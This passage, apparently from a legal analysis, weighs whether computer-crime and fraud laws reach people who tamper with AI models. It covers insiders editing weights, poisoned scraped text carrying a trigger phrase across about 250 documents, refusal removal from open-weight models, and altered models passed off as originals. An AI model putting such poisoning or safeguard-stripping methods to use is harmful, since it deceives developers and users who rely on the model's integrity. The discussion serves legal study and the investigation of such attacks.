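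| An employee with access edits them | Probably not | Yes, with proof of intent | Doubtful, as the employee may not be a third party | Only after death or injury |
| Someone posts poisoned text that a developer scrapes | No | Disputed | Data poisoning | Probably not as a modification |
| Someone alters an open-weight model and says so | No | No | None for the person who alters it | No |
| Someone alters an open-weight model and passes it off as the original | Probably not | Arguable | Model poisoning, if the victim trains it further | Probably not |

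The case against the intruder is the simplest. In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues similarly called it a straightforward violation for an attacker to alter a model while somebody is downloading it. The case against the employee is almost as strong if the edit plainly served someone else's interests, for example because a supplier paid for it.

Scraped text is the hardest case for a prosecutor. Unlike the teenagers in Calo and colleagues' example, who sent their pictures to the lender, someone who posts text on a public website sends nothing to the developer, whose software collects it. The prosecutor would have to argue that the author caused the transmission by publishing where a crawler was likely to look, and did so to damage a model. Intent would be easier to prove for a nonsense trigger phrase repeated across 250 documents, the number that worked in Souly and colleagues' experiments,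 than for 250 essays praising a politician. People publish essays to persuade, and hoping to persuade a future language model as well is not obviously a crime.

Someone who openly alters an open-weight model is working with their own copy on their own computer, and the developer has usually given everyone permission to modify it. Removing the model's refusals may breach its licence, but that is a matter of contract or copyright. SB 53's requirement that developers describe how they protect model weights covers only unreleased weights, so developers do not have to prevent changes to released copies under that law. Anyone who uses the altered model to commit fraud is still liable for the fraud.

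Passing off an altered model as the original adds deception. In their 2020 paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues found that attacks on the supply chain can involve both US offences, but they were considering an attacker who gets past security measures. Uploading an altered copy to one's own account under a misleading name doesn't require that. The damage offence is more likely to apply, since prosecutors have used it against people who send trojans, which victims often install themselves because they mistake them for other programs.

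The defence could reply that the victim's computer never held the unaltered model, so nothing on it lost its integrity. That argument probably fails, because the CFAA protects systems as well as files. If a customer service system treated suppliers equally before the company installed the altered model and favours one of them afterwards, the system itself is impaired.

Fraud law might be simpler. In their 2018 paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues expected prosecutors to add a charge of wire fraud (fraud committed by electronic communication) against someone who tricks a bank's software into misreading cheques. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, so the charge would fit an altered model that steers customers toward a supplier, but hardly one given away to spread a political loyalty.

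### Prosecutions and evidence

None of these scholars cites a prosecution for altering a model's weights or poisoning its training data. Calo and colleagues relied on hypothetical cases, and in 2018 Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote that judges had had little reason to apply existing law to attacks on machine learning. *Thomas*, the closest precedent among the rulings discussed here, involved backups and email.

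Siva Kumar and colleagues also advised developers to design their systems with investigations in mind, with suitable logs, alerts during an attack and plans for responding to one. This advice is especially relevant to changed values because every offence in the comparison above requires the attacker to have acted deliberately or, in Britain, at least recklessly. The altered model may not show whether anybody intended the change, so investigators would need other evidence, such as access logs, payments or messages between the people involved.
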